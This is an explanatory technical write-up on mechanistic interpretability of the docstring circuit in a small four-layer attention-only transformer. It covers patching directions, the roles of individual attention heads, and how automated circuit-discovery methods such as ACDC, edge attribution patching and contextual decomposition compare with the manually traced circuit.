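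The code lists 24 connections, whereas Conmy and colleagues count 37 in the same circuit. The totals agree if one also counts the 13 steps by which the queries, keys and values in the list feed into their own heads. A more important omission is that the list gives head 1.4 only value inputs, and none for its query or key. The list therefore shows which word 1.4 carries, but not why the head attends to the comma's neighbour at one position and to the docstring argument at another. The missing link from head 0.2 is part of this gap, and the programmer noted in a comment that 0.2 is "not included for some reason".

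The wiring is best read as a well-supported hypothesis about the main route. The circuit performed much worse when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* enforced the listed connections and token positions than it had as a plain set of heads.

### Why they patched from corrupted to clean

All the results above come from putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call putting clean activations into a corrupted run denoising. Noising tests whether the model needs an activation to keep its behaviour, while denoising tests whether restoring an activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two can give quite different lists of heads, depending on how the heads work together.

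The movers' comparison is close to an AND because it requires `size` in both the query and the key. A corrupted prompt could replace `size` with `river` in the docstring and with `table` in the definition.

- **Noising.** Put head 1.4's corrupted output at param_3 into the clean run. The query now carries `river`, the key still carries `size`, and the match fails. Corrupting head 2.0's output at C_def breaks the match from the other side. Both heads show up.
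- **Denoising.** Put 1.4's clean output at param_3 into the corrupted run. The query now carries `size`, but the key still carries `table`, so there is still no match. Restoring only 2.0's output fails in the same way. Neither head shows up, although restoring the output of the movers themselves would help.

A denoising patch late in the model can succeed without revealing most of a circuit. The clean output of head 3.0 already reflects everything that earlier heads did on the clean prompt, so restoring it gives little evidence about which of those heads were necessary.

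With an OR, denoising has the advantage instead. Suppose two heads both carry `size` to param_3 and either is enough. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still supplies the word, so noising finds neither. Restoring either one in a corrupted run repairs the query, so denoising finds both. Real models contain approximate versions of this arrangement. In the indirect object identification circuit, when researchers disable a name mover head, a backup head compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such backups usually make up only part of the loss, about 70% in one study they cite, so noising can often still detect the original head but underestimates its effect.

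Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER, in which several components contribute to a sum and removing any one of them lowers it. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 look like an example, since both add to the logit of the right name. They propose patching in both directions and comparing the results. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. The classification works only if the two searches are about equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, some ADDERs will look like ANDs or ORs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which deals with changes to models after their initial training, uses the same scheme.

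For the docstring circuit, the choice of direction probably mattered less than the AND example suggests, because each of the three corruptions removes only one piece of information. If only the docstring names change, the key at C_def still carries `size`, so restoring head 1.4's output at param_3 should be enough to repair the match, and denoising would also find the head. Direction matters more when a corruption changes both the docstring and the definition, as the one Conmy and colleagues used did.

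Heimersheim and Janiak ran essentially all their experiments in both directions, noising and denoising, and chose the plots that contained all the information, according to a reply one of them wrote to a reader. He recommends checking both. He had generally had more success with noising, while Nanda's tutorials usually start with denoising.

The longer prompts also remove a likely alternative to matching names, which is counting lines. On the short prompts, a model that could no longer match the names could still find the answer by counting, and head 1.4 would look less important than it is.

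## Working out what each attention head does

Patching identifies the heads that carry argument names through the docstring circuit. A label such as "previous-token head" also describes a rule for where a head attends. Researchers usually choose a label by looking at a head's attention pattern, the set of attention weights from each position to the earlier ones. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises researchers for choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after the task or the pattern, even though the pattern depends on the input and one head can serve several purposes. Heimersheim and Janiak tested the labels of some docstring heads by changing the prompt or the heads' attention. Other labels are based only on how a pattern looks and deserve less trust.

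### Two roles for head 1.4

Head 1.4 looks like a fuzzy previous-token head at the comma after `size` and an induction head at the last `param`, but induction alone could explain both. In `state, size,` the token after the first comma is `size`, so an induction head at the second comma would attend to `size`, which is also the previous token.

Heimersheim and Janiak separated the two rules with an artificial prompt of six tokens: BOS, S, A, B, C, S. BOS is a special token that marks the beginning of the text, S is the same token both times, and A, B and C are different random words. At the second S, an induction head would attend to A, the token that followed the first S. A previous-token head would attend to C. Head 1.4 does either, depending on S:

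| Token used as S | Where head 1.4 attends from the second S |
|---|---|
| `param` | mostly A, as an induction head would |
| a new line followed by six spaces | mostly A |
| a comma | the comma itself and the last few tokens |
| `=` | the last few tokens, with less on the current one |
| most other words, such as `lemon` or `oil` | only BOS |

The new line with six spaces plays much the same part as `param` in another docstring style, so the first two rows fit together.

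The head's behavior doesn't depend only on the current token, though. With a comma as S, replacing C with an equals sign gives the prompt BOS, comma, A, B, `=`, comma. The head now behaves like an induction head and attends to A. Heimersheim and Janiak think this is useful for arguments with default values. In `size=None, files="/home"`, the token before the comma is `None`, while the argument's name, `size`, comes right after the previous comma. They suspect that the head's query or keys depend on other heads' output, but did not find out which.

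These results come from changing the prompt and watching the attention weights. This gives good evidence about what the head's attention depends on, and better evidence than inspecting one attention pattern. It doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on that attention in these artificial prompts.

The last row of the table also involves interpretation, because Heimersheim and Janiak treat a head that attends only to BOS as inactive. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to some token even when none is useful. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) supports this reading in Mistral-7B, a much larger model. The experiment took the weight that a head gave to such a default token, called an attention sink, and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the layers tested, this did more damage than setting the head's output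 to zero. But attention to BOS can also carry information, as it does in heads 0.4 and 1.2.

### Head 1.4 outside docstrings

A follow-up in November 2023 examined head 1.4 on ordinary text and code. The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights, each holding the weights from one position. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its attention.

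The most common category was "previous", for heads that attend to a few recent tokens. The next most common were "inactive", for heads that attend to the tokens marking the beginning and end of a text, and "unknown". Another category combined previous-token attention with basic induction.

The scheme left about 87% of the rows from a new line followed by three spaces unclassified, and about the same share for seven spaces. Many of these rows probably belong to a behaviour the researchers noticed but had not defined in advance, in which the head attends from one indented new line to an earlier one with a bigger indentation. They also occasionally saw the head attend from `width` to recent arithmetic operators.

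Even the classified rows could be less simple than their labels. In one row labeled "previous", for the `dict` token in `collections.defaultdict`, the head attended more to `collections` than to the nearer tokens `.` and `default`.

The researchers then tested whether three of the behaviours affected the model's predictions. They wrote templates resembling code in the training data, each with one position where head 1.4 showed the behaviour and one obvious next token. At that position, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that attended only to BOS.

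| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first: normal, ablated | Mean probability of the right token: normal, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Making the same replacement at other positions had little effect. In the induction prompts, for example, it lowered the probability by less than 5 percentage points. The head therefore matters at the positions we would expect from its attention pattern. The replacement is also a fairly small change, because head 1.4 attends only to BOS on plenty of ordinary text.

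*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites head 1.4 as an example of a head with several functions, and warns that ablating such a head shows that it matters but not which function it serves. Ablating the head at one position at a time partly solves this problem, but it still removes everything the head reads at that position, so the claim that one particular source token matters depends on the attention pattern. The researchers also wrote the templates to elicit each behaviour, so the templates can't show how often that behaviour helps in ordinary text.

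### Whether several behaviours mean several functions

The follow-up calls head 1.4 polysemantic, meaning it performs different functions in different contexts. The researchers guessed that using one head for many purposes saves parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on understanding how the head does this.

One head could in principle follow several rules, because its attention score can be a sum of separate terms. One term could compare the current token with a record of what came before each earlier token, as induction requires, while another favours nearby positions. The query at `param` would make the first term large, and the query at a comma would make the second large. Nobody has shown that head 1.4 works this way.

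Many other heads also have several roles. In GPT-2 small, researchers who broke down attention outputs into simpler features estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by operation. For the median head, the best-fitting operation covered less than a quarter of the attention that did not go to sinks.

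In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 across a wide range of text. Earlier work had described one of these heads as helping to measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. The *HeadVis* researchers found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as `1` and `776`, and the parts of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which made the researchers fairly confident that the behaviours were unrelated. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor their analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit.

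A head with one function can also appear to have several. This may be true of a second head in the same model, which earlier work found selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, and which also acts in classification tasks and dialogues. Luger and colleagues think it probably has one general function, finding the content the model is about to repeat, but they are not fully convinced. A different-looking pattern is therefore weak evidence of a different function. For head 1.4, the six-token prompt gives a stronger reason to separate induction from previous-token attention, because the head reads from different places when only S changes. There is less evidence on whether its attention to indentation is a third function or part of something broader.

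They also suggest testing this more directly by finding weights for several heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output. Nobody has reported doing this for head 1.4.

Another difficulty is that an attention pattern shows which position a head reads, but not what information the head gets from it. Head 2.0, for example, attends to a comma but collects the name `size` there. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

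The label may also fail because a single head is the wrong unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on artificial sequences whose correct computation was known in advance. Several heads could share one part of the computation, and a single head could contribute to several parts. A head could therefore look meaningless alone even when the heads together did exactly what the theory predicted. The unclassified rows of head 1.4 could include such cases, and sorting one head's patterns into finer categories would not reveal them.

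### Head 0.4 and position from the causal mask

Under a simple induction rule, head 1.4 would attend from the last `param` equally to `state` and `size`. It attends more to `size`, which requires some information about which line is more recent.

Head 1.4's attention barely changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the positional embeddings of `state` and `size` in the docstring before they reached the head, even though these embeddings are the obvious source. The results were similar when they swapped the embeddings for the whole line, or allowed for positional information that layer 0 heads might have copied.

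The causal mask is another possible source. It lets a head read only the current and earlier positions, so the number of tokens competing for attention grows along the text. Head 0.4 gives nearly the same score to most tokens but a much higher one to BOS. Number the positions from 1, with BOS first. If every score were equal, the softmax at position $n$ would divide the attention among $n$ tokens and BOS would get a weight of $1/n$. If the score for BOS is higher by $s$, its weight becomes

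$$w_n = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}.$$

The weight falls as $n$ grows, even though none of the scores depends on position. By a rough count of the longer example prompt, `state` in the docstring is the 27th token and `size` the 34th. Taking $s = 3$ as an invented value gives:

| Position $n$ | BOS weight with equal scores | BOS weight with $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
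| 27 | 0.037 | 0.44 |
| 34 | 0.029 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.17 |

To be useful, the weight has to affect the head's output. Let $b$ be what the head would write if it read only BOS, and $r$ what it would write if it read only the other tokens, treated here as the same at every position. The output is then

$$w_n b + (1 - w_n) r = r + w_n (b - r).$$

The amount of the fixed vector $b - r$ in the stream therefore falls with position. Head 1.4 could use this amount in its keys to lower the scores of earlier positions. If it multiplied $w_n$ by −12, the score for `size` would exceed the score for `state` by about 0.7, and `size` would get twice as much attention as `state`. If head 0.4 scored all positions equally instead of giving BOS a high score, the multiplier would have to be about −91 to produce the same preference.

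The idea that a model can get position from the causal mask is older than the docstring circuit. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found that models with no explicit positional information still represent absolute position, and conjectured that causal attention lets them estimate how many tokens came before. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this is possible by constructing a head with identical keys and a non-zero value only for BOS. The head writes exactly $1/n$, which an MLP converts into the position. The toy model has no MLPs, but head 1.4 only needs to distinguish the later of two lines, and a number that decreases with position is enough for that. Unlike the models in these studies, attn-only-4l also has positional embeddings,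 which makes its use of the mask more surprising.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested their explanation by comparing head 1.4's attention in a normal run with its attention in three runs where they swapped the positional embeddings of the two docstring names, head 0.4's attention patterns at those names, or both. Head 1.4 normally attended less to `state` than to the other name, but swapping the attention patterns reversed this. They concluded that head 0.4's pattern was the decisive factor.

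This is strong evidence that head 1.4 uses head 0.4's output to choose the later line. No attention layer lies between them, so the effect must be direct. The evidence that the position comes from the mask is weaker, because it depends on inferring from head 0.4's attention pattern that its scores are nearly constant. Head 0.4 also has access to positional embeddings, which could influence its scores, and exchanging embeddings at the input to head 1.4 doesn't rule this out. One could test whether the mask is enough by setting head 0.4's scores to a constant, with a fixed higher score for BOS, and checking whether head 1.4 still prefers `size`.

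Work on larger models has tested the mask more directly. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, whose positional encoding gives each head only the distance between tokens. They removed the causal mask and measured how much information about absolute position remained in the attention scores. At the first five positions, they attributed between 49% (Mistral) and 80% (Qwen) of that information to the mask. The total information about absolute position became small after about 25 tokens.

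The two docstring names come slightly later than that, but the fading may not apply to head 0.4. Ruscio and colleagues derive it for heads whose scores fall so quickly with distance that distant tokens add almost nothing to the softmax denominator. If a head's scores are nearly constant, each new token adds about the same amount to the denominator, so the weight on BOS keeps falling.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), however, found in experiments that models with a causal mask but no positional encoding could learn a preference for the beginning of a sequence, but not for other places. The paper concludes that the mask creates a bias towards early tokens and is not a full positional encoding. Head 1.4's preference for the later line is the opposite of that bias. The exchange of attention patterns shows that, at least in this model, a later head can still use a signal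 from the mask to favour recent tokens.

### Head 0.5 as a second copy of the embedding

Head 0.5 looks like a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token. Patching its output at B_def, C_def or B_doc can change the logit difference by up to 1.1, more than twice the full model's average of 0.5. This effect has little to do with matching `size` in the docstring to `size` in the definition.

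In layer 0, a head reads only embeddings. Write $e$ for the embedding of the current word and $p_j$ for the positional embedding at position $j$. If the head attends only to copies of that word, its output (setting layer normalisation aside) is

$$W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}(e + p_j) = W_O W_V e + W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij} p_j.$$

The weights sum to 1, so the first term is the same however the head divides its attention among the copies. Only the positional term depends on which copy the head attends to. Apart from that term, the head just applies a fixed linear transformation to the current word's embedding.

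Heimersheim and Janiak forced every position in head 0.5 to attend only to itself, which stopped the head from reading earlier copies but kept its transformation. The logit difference fell by less than 0.1. About 74% of that small drop came from B_doc, through its effect on head 1.4's keys, and the drop largely disappeared when they ablated the heads outside their proposed circuit.

The two experiments together make this one of the best-supported labels in the circuit. Patching shows that the model depends on the head's output, and fixing the head's attention shows that the model hardly depends on the duplicate-token behaviour, which is what a researcher would have described from the attention pattern alone.

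Head 0.5 also makes connections harder to trace. A later head can read a word from its embedding or from the transformed copy that head 0.5 adds. A method that checks only for direct connections to the embedding will miss the copy, and a later head that uses the copy may appear to depend on duplicate tokens when it needs only the current word.

### Head 1.2 and the names in the docstring

Head 1.2 also has the attention pattern of a duplicate-token head. At a name in the docstring, it divides its attention among that name, the earlier copy in the definition and BOS. A name in the definition has no earlier copy, so the head divides its attention only between that name and BOS. If the scores were equal, BOS would get a third of the attention in the docstring and half in the definition.

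When Heimersheim and Janiak redirected head 1.2's attention among BOS and the two copies, only the amount going to BOS affected the model's performance. They also gave a later head the corrupted output of an earlier one and measured how much the later head's output changed. This showed that head 1.2's output affects the argument movers, heads 3.0 and 3.6.

Head 3.0 attends mostly to names in the definition, but also a little to `size` in the docstring. Copying from there would make the model wrongly predict `size` again. Varying head 1.2's attention to BOS changed how much head 3.0 attended to the docstring's `size`. Heimersheim and Janiak concluded that head 1.2 marks the docstring names, which makes the movers attend to them less.

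This mechanism explains an odd result from the earlier patching experiments. Replacing `state` and `size` only in the definition also changed activations at the same names in the docstring, where the text was unchanged. Without the earlier copy, head 1.2 has one fewer place to attend, so its output at the docstring name changes.

Corrupting the head's output has a modest effect on the logit difference. The change is −0.12 at A_doc or B_doc, about a quarter of the model's average logit difference, +0.05 at A_def or B_def, and −0.20 at C_def. These signs are consistent with head 1.2 raising the movers' attention to every name in the definition and lowering it for names in the docstring, since more attention to C increases the logit difference and more attention to A or B reduces it.

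However, the largest change is at C_def, where there is no docstring name to suppress. Head 1.2 attends to C_def itself and writes information about the word there, so corrupting its output may also interfere with copying the answer, which could explain some of the change. An intervention gives fairly good evidence that head 1.2 influences where head 3.0 attends, but it is less certain how much of head 1.2's benefit comes from suppressing docstring names.

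### Head 2.2 and the heads without a clear role

Head 2.2 works against the circuit, and removing it together with head 0.0 raises accuracy. Heimersheim and Janiak call it "some sort of negative head", which describes only the direction of its effect on one score. The head could be lowering the right name's logit, raising a wrong one, or disturbing the keys that the movers read at C_def, where patching shows it writes information about the answer. The logit difference combines the first two effects, so measuring it doesn't separate them.

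A head that hurts performance on these prompts may well be useful elsewhere. The model was trained on ordinary text and code, where avoiding a word that has just appeared may improve predictions. One could look for such a rule by ablating head 2.2 across the training data and recording which tokens become more or less likely.

Three other labels rest mainly on how the heads' attention patterns look. Head 0.1 seems to behave somewhat like head 1.2, and head 1.0 looks like another fuzzy previous-token head, though Heimersheim and Janiak wondered whether it was a duplicate-token head. Head 2.3 attends about equally to all the names in the definition. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only after most of the model's other heads have been ablated, so they may be backups, or they may do something the circuit's description leaves out.

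Nanda suggested testing head 2.3 by swapping the answer with one of the filler arguments in the definition and patching in the head's output. If the head reads all the names equally, the swap should leave its output almost unchanged, and the patch should have almost no effect. A clear effect would mean that the head distinguishes the answer's position from the others, even though its attention pattern looks even.

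## Searching for the circuit automatically

Tracing the docstring circuit by hand took many patching experiments, and much of the work was repetitive enough to automate. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, published a program to do this called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) and checked it against circuits that people had already traced, including this one. The docstring model is a convenient test case because it is small enough for a program to patch every connection separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, thought this would take too much computation for their comparisons in GPT-2 small.

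In Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau says ACDC is well known more for its framing than for its algorithm. ACDC treats circuit discovery as something a program can do, and scores the program by comparing its output with known circuits. The docstring case is useful for examining this scoring method because the known circuit is itself incomplete.

### How ACDC prunes the graph

ACDC represents the model as a graph of nodes and edges. In attn-only-4l, every head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, and each input can receive the embedding and the output of any head in an earlier layer. That gives 1,248 edges into the heads and 33 into the final output. Adding the 96 steps from the queries, keys and values into their own heads gives the total of 1,377 that Conmy and colleagues report.

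To remove an edge, ACDC gives the receiving node the value that the edge carries on a corrupted prompt. It then compares the output of the pruned graph $H$ with that of the full model $G$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t p_G(t) \log \frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}.$$

The sum is over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. The search averages the divergence over the prompts and proceeds as follows.

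1. Run the corrupted prompts and store the activations. Start with every edge in the graph.
2. Go to the output node and test the edges that enter it one at a time, starting with those from the latest layer.
3. For each edge, substitute the corrupted value and measure how far the divergence rises above its value for the current graph. If the rise is less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
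4. Repeat this for each earlier node, working back to the embedding.

If a head has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can no longer affect the output, so the search drops them too.

In an invented example, only three edges, X, Y and Z, enter the output, and the vocabulary consists of `shape` and `files`. The full model gives `shape` a probability of 0.60, and the threshold is 0.095.

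| Edge tested | Already dropped | Probability of `shape` without the edge | Divergence | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | none | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 | drop |
| Y | X | 0.30 | 0.192 | 0.187 | keep |
| Z | X | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.040 | drop |

The search returns Y alone, with a divergence of 0.045. The threshold limits the loss at each step but not the total, so small losses can add up over hundreds of edges. On the docstring task, a search with a threshold of 0.095 ended with a divergence of 1.2.

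The order of testing can also affect which parts the search keeps. Suppose X and Y carry the same word and either is enough. If the search tests X first, dropping it has little effect because Y is still there. Dropping Y afterwards has a large effect, so the search keeps Y. If it had tested Y first, it would have kept X instead. Conmy and colleagues mention one case, on a different task, where the order changed their results.

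### What ACDC found in the docstring model

Conmy and colleagues compared the graphs from their searches with two versions of the manual circuit. One has all the connections between its eight heads, and the other has only the specific wiring, which they count as 37 edges (39 in one passage):

| Graph | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
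| ACDC with KL divergence, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Manual circuit, eight heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Manual circuit, specific wiring | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge graph is very similar to the manual wiring. It includes heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, which make up most of the route described earlier. It also includes possible connections for head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added to their circuit only to improve its performance, without knowing where it connected.

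The 34-edge graph omits heads 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. The ACDC paper is inconsistent about whether 1.2 belongs to the manual circuit, because it refers to eight main heads but names only seven, leaving out 1.2. Its comparison shows that 1.2 does belong, since the five shared heads and the three missing ones make eight. Hsu and colleagues give the same eight.

The heads were omitted for different reasons. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 can't matter under this test because their output barely changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the search drops them at any reasonable threshold. Head 1.2 does respond to the argument names, but its effect is modest. It appears in the 258-edge graph and in the 98-edge graph found with logit difference.

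Heads that harm performance, such as 2.2, pose a different problem. A search that tries to maximise the logit difference treats removing them as an improvement. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods systematically miss such heads. KL divergence should help in principle because it penalises any departure from the full model, but on the indirect object task, searches using it recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

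To save time, the searches also treated each head as one node for the whole prompt. Even if the resulting graph includes head 1.4, it cannot show that the head does one job at the comma and another at the last `param`.

### Scoring a search

A stricter threshold makes the search return fewer edges, so a single graph is a poor basis for comparing methods. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and recorded the true-positive rate, which is the share of the manual circuit's edges that the search found, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of all other edges that it included. Plotting the first against the second gives a ROC curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for a random one.

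On the docstring task, ACDC scored 0.982 with KL divergence and 0.972 with logit difference. Subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, scored 0.937 and 0.942. A method that ranks components by a gradient-based importance score got 0.805 and 0.821. According to the paper's text, ACDC works better on docstrings with logit difference, but its score is slightly higher with KL divergence.

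An AUC near 1 can still allow many wrong edges relative to the circuit's size, because the manual wiring has only 37 of the 1,377 edges. A false-positive rate of 1% would add 13 wrong edges, about a third of the size of the circuit. A rate of 5% would add 67, and the graph would then contain more wrong edges than right ones.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects together. If $L$ is the logit difference and $e$ is the vector that an edge carries, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

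$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

The first factor is how much the edge changes between prompts. The second is the gradient, or how sensitive the logit difference is to a small change in the edge. In an invented example, an edge carries (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (3, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). The estimate is $2 \times (-0.5) + (-1) \times 0.2 = -1.2$, so corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

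The method needs only two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, and one backward pass. One backward pass is enough because each node's input is the sum of the edges entering it, so all those edges have the same gradient. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, sort them by absolute size and keep the top $k$ edges.

Because EAP relies on gradients, it fails completely when the metric is KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been corrupted, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used logit difference on the docstring task.

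EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC on two other tasks, but on docstrings ACDC with KL divergence did better. Running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained also beat EAP alone. In the 2024 version of the paper, Syed and colleagues report average scores on the docstring task of −0.68 for edges in the manual circuit and 0.02 for the rest. EAP therefore distinguishes the two groups fairly well on average.

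EAP is much less accurate for individual edges. When Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with the effects of actually patching each edge, they found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as EAP overstating effects about twofold. But a weak correlation also flattens the line. If they used ordinary least squares, the slope equals the correlation, about 0.52, times the ratio of the two standard deviations. That ratio is then about 1.02, so the estimates and the true effects vary by about the same amount. The problem looks more like large errors on individual edges than a uniform doubling.

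Some of the errors are very large. For one edge into the key of head 1.4, EAP predicted a big increase in the logit difference, but patching produced only a slight one. Syed and colleagues blended the clean and corrupted values in different proportions and found that the score rose steeply at first, then levelled off or fell. They saw similar curves for edges from the embedding into the keys of the two mover heads and suggested that a blend of two words' embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

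### Averaging the gradient

EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is a later variant by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov that reduces this problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) writes the score as

$$\left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|$$

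and uses $m = 5$ points.

Suppose that moving an edge a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its corrupted value changes the score by $4\lambda - 3.5\lambda^2$. Full corruption, at $\lambda = 1$, changes it by 0.5. EAP uses only the slope at $\lambda = 0$ and predicts a change of 4. The slope is $4 - 7\lambda$, which equals 4, 2.6, 1.2, −0.2 and −1.6 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging these gives an estimate of 1.2, which is still too high but much closer. With more points, the average would approach 0.5.

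The real method is less exact than this because it blends the input embeddings, which changes every activation in the model at once. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains this problem and also describes the opposite of the docstring error, in which EAP can miss an important edge because the score is flat near the clean prompt and the gradient there is too small. Averaging helps with both errors. It also makes KL divergence usable, since the gradient is generally not zero away from the clean prompt.

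Hsu and colleagues left EAP-IG out of their docstring comparison because earlier results had shown that it performed about as well as EAP on their tasks but took several times as long.

### Contextual decomposition

Hsu and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), uses no gradients. It splits a head's output into an irrelevant part, $\gamma$, which is the output's average over corrupted prompts, and a relevant part, $\beta$, which is its deviation from that average. It then carries both parts forward through the model, using a separate rule for each kind of operation.

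For a linear layer, the method multiplies each part by the weights and adds a share of the bias proportional to the part's size. Suppose a head outputs 5, of which 3 is the average and 2 the deviation, and the next layer doubles its input and adds 1. The doubled parts are 6 and 4, and the bias of 1 splits into 0.6 and 0.4. This gives $\gamma = 6.6$ and $\beta = 4.4$, which add up to the layer's output of 11. The relevance of the head to a later component is the total size of $\beta$ there divided by the total size of $\gamma$.

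The search finds the heads most relevant to the output, then those most relevant to the heads it has just found, and so on. After each round, it removes heads that the circuit doesn't need. Because relevance has no sign, the search can find heads that harm performance as well as heads that help.

Hsu and colleagues describe these equations as involving no approximations. The two parts do always add up to the real activation, but the division between them is a choice. For an attention score, the product of query and key has four terms:

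$$(\beta_q + \gamma_q)(\beta_k + \gamma_k) = \beta_q\beta_k + \beta_q\gamma_k + \gamma_q\beta_k + \gamma_q\gamma_k.$$

CD-T counts only the first as relevant, so a head that changes a later head's keys but not its queries gets no credit for redirecting attention. Head 2.0 fits this description fairly well, because it mainly marks the answer's position for the movers' keys. This may be why the published CD-T circuit for docstrings does not include it.

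That circuit appears in a results table whose row names are easy to misread. "Their circuit" is the one by Heimersheim and Janiak, and "our circuit" is the one found by CD-T. The scores cover only prompts that the full model completes correctly:

| Row in the table | Heads | Mean logit difference | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | all 32 | 3.661 | 100% |
| All attention heads ablated | none | −2.095 | 0% |
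| Their circuit | the manual eight | 2.884 | 54% |
| Augmented circuit | the manual eight plus 0.1, 1.0, 2.3 | 3.524 | 66% |
| Our circuit | CD-T: 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 3.235 | 57% |

The list for CD-T has ten entries, but 1.4 appears twice, so it includes only nine different heads. Elsewhere the paper gives the circuit's size as 31.3% of the model's heads, which is ten of 32, so the repeated entry could be a misprint for a different head, possibly even 2.0. The value −2.095 also appears in the same row for a task about comparing years. It is impossible there, because that task's score is a difference between two probabilities and can't fall below −1. It may have been copied from the docstring results.

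CD-T's AUC averaged 97% over three tasks, and it took seconds where ACDC took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and did slightly worse on two of the tasks, which suggests that the two methods performed about equally on the third, docstrings.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Conmy and colleagues. Hsu and colleagues scored heads instead of edges, and their reference circuit included heads 0.2 and 0.4. A search that drops those two heads because they have no effect on these prompts therefore loses points under Hsu and colleagues' scoring but not under Conmy and colleagues'.

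### What agreement with the manual circuit proves

The head lists give a clearer picture than the scores:

| Circuit | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual eight | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, $\tau = 0.095$ | 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| EAP, threshold 0.244 | all eight | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5 | 3.0, 3.6 and 3.7 |
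| CD-T | 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 and 3.6 |

Heads 0.5, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6 are in every row. Because the three searches measure importance in different ways, this is good evidence that these heads matter on these prompts. All three searches also found head 1.0, which is not among the eight heads found manually. EAP's graph contains 19 of the 32 heads, so being in it is weaker evidence that a head matters. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 may be there only because of errors in EAP's estimates.

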